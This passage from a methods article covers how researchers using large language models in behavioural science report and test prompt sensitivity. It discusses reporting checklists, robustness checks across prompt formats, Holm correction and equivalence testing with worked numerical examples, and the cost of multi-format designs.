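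Current reporting standards don't require this much. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, lists 14 core items, each supported by more than two-thirds of an expert panel. They include the exact prompts, the system-wide instructions and any processing of the output. None requires results under other wordings, and the reason for choosing a prompt is an optional item. A study with one prompt can therefore meet the whole checklist.

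Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard because prompt choices usually go undisclosed. Discarded prompts belong in the report too. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) repeats Morris's warning that researchers seldom report how many prompts failed or how the successful ones differed.

### Checks that reassure too easily

A robustness check is easy to pass if the prompt formats barely differ. Sixteen versions that differ only by a synonym will probably give similar results, even if a different layout would change them. It is useful to check whether the formats change the untreated rate. If none of them do, either the model is insensitive to format or the formats were too similar, and only testing more varied formats can distinguish the two.

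A model that can't do the task can also produce a narrow range. One of the models in Sharma and colleagues' test varied by only 7 points between wordings, much less than the commercial model, but it did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

Choosing prompt variants because they agree makes their agreement look like independent confirmation when it isn't. Vaccaro gives the example of picking three models this way from thousands of specifications. Hu and Ramachandran similarly argue that choosing the best phrasing after seeing the results measures the researcher's search as much as the model. Desai and colleagues note that even an honest comparison of prompts only finds the best one in a small, arbitrary set and can't establish that it is better in general.

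Researchers also mistake an effect that is significant in one format but not in another for a failure to replicate. Only a direct test of the interaction addresses whether the effect differs between formats. Suppose the effect is 4 points in one format and 3 in another, each with a standard error of 1.8. The first is significant (p = 0.03) and the second isn't (p = 0.09), but the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of 2.5, so there is no evidence that the effect differs between formats.

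Testing many formats also creates false positives. If a treatment has no effect in any of 16 formats, the chance of at least one significant result is 56%. Sharma and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.0031. If the p-value is below that threshold, the correction compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 15, and so on until one is above its threshold.

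### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. To conclude that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The usual one, called two one-sided tests, starts from the assumption that the effect is large and looks for evidence against it. With m as the smallest effect that matters, it tries to reject both of these hypotheses:

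effect ≤ −m

effect ≥ +m

Rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the test as shifting the burden of proof.

In the 16-format design, suppose the average gender effect is 1 point and m is 3. If effects vary between formats by 2 points, the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2, and the researcher can call the average effect negligible. If they vary by 8 points, the interval runs from −2.6 to 4.6, and the researcher can't tell whether the average effect is negligible. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test. Even the first result applies only to the average, so the effect in a particular format may not be negligible.

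Showing that two formats produce similar effects takes even more data. With 500 different vignettes in each format, the 90% interval for the difference between the effects extends about 4.2 points either side of the estimate, so even identical estimates wouldn't show that the effects are within 3 points of each other.

The result depends on the margin, and researchers choose it in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *GENIE* (2026) also uses a fifth of a standard deviation to test whether paraphrasing changes a measure of a text's novelty. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets the margin at 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test at 3 and 7.

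A real difference can count as equivalence if the margin is wide enough. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test, although four showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles whose difficulty levels are just as broad. In the clinic example, it would allow a model to send women to a clinic 10 percentage points more often than men and still count as unbiased.

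### Cost, and when a small check is enough

Using 16 formats doesn't have to cost 16 times as much as using one, though this is a common objection. It does if every item runs in every format, but the worked design makes the same number of calls with 16 formats as with one. The extra expense is in writing and checking the variants. Calls can also be cheap. Sharma and colleagues spent about $5 on the entire evaluation of their commercial model. The objection is stronger for agents that work for hours on each task.

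Money spent on repeating one prompt is often better spent on varying another part of the design. *GYROval* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 acted as a judge. For the same $6.38, swapping the order of the options gave 62.5% agreement, slightly more than the 60.9% from taking more samples in one order. In Messing's safety data, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. The full design, with five prompts and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge but reduced the error by only another 5%.

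A pilot can show where the variation lies, but it isn't always worth running. In an example from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the pilot took 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan. Planning this way is worthwhile only if the researcher reuses the pilot's results for many evaluations or can use earlier data instead of running a pilot.

Sometimes a small check is enough. A company that will deploy one fixed prompt can test only that prompt, on many items, if its claim is limited to that prompt. A small check may also be enough if a pilot finds that wording hardly matters. Across four prompt variants, Messing measured accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3% on an exam-style test, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. However, those variants shared an answer format, and the figures are for scores. A pilot for a causal claim would have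 to measure the effect itself in a few dissimilar formats.

Very large effects need fewer formats. If the standard deviation of the effect across formats is 8 points, four formats give a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way, even with unlimited items. An interval that wide would exclude zero if the estimated effect were 50 points, but not if it were 5.
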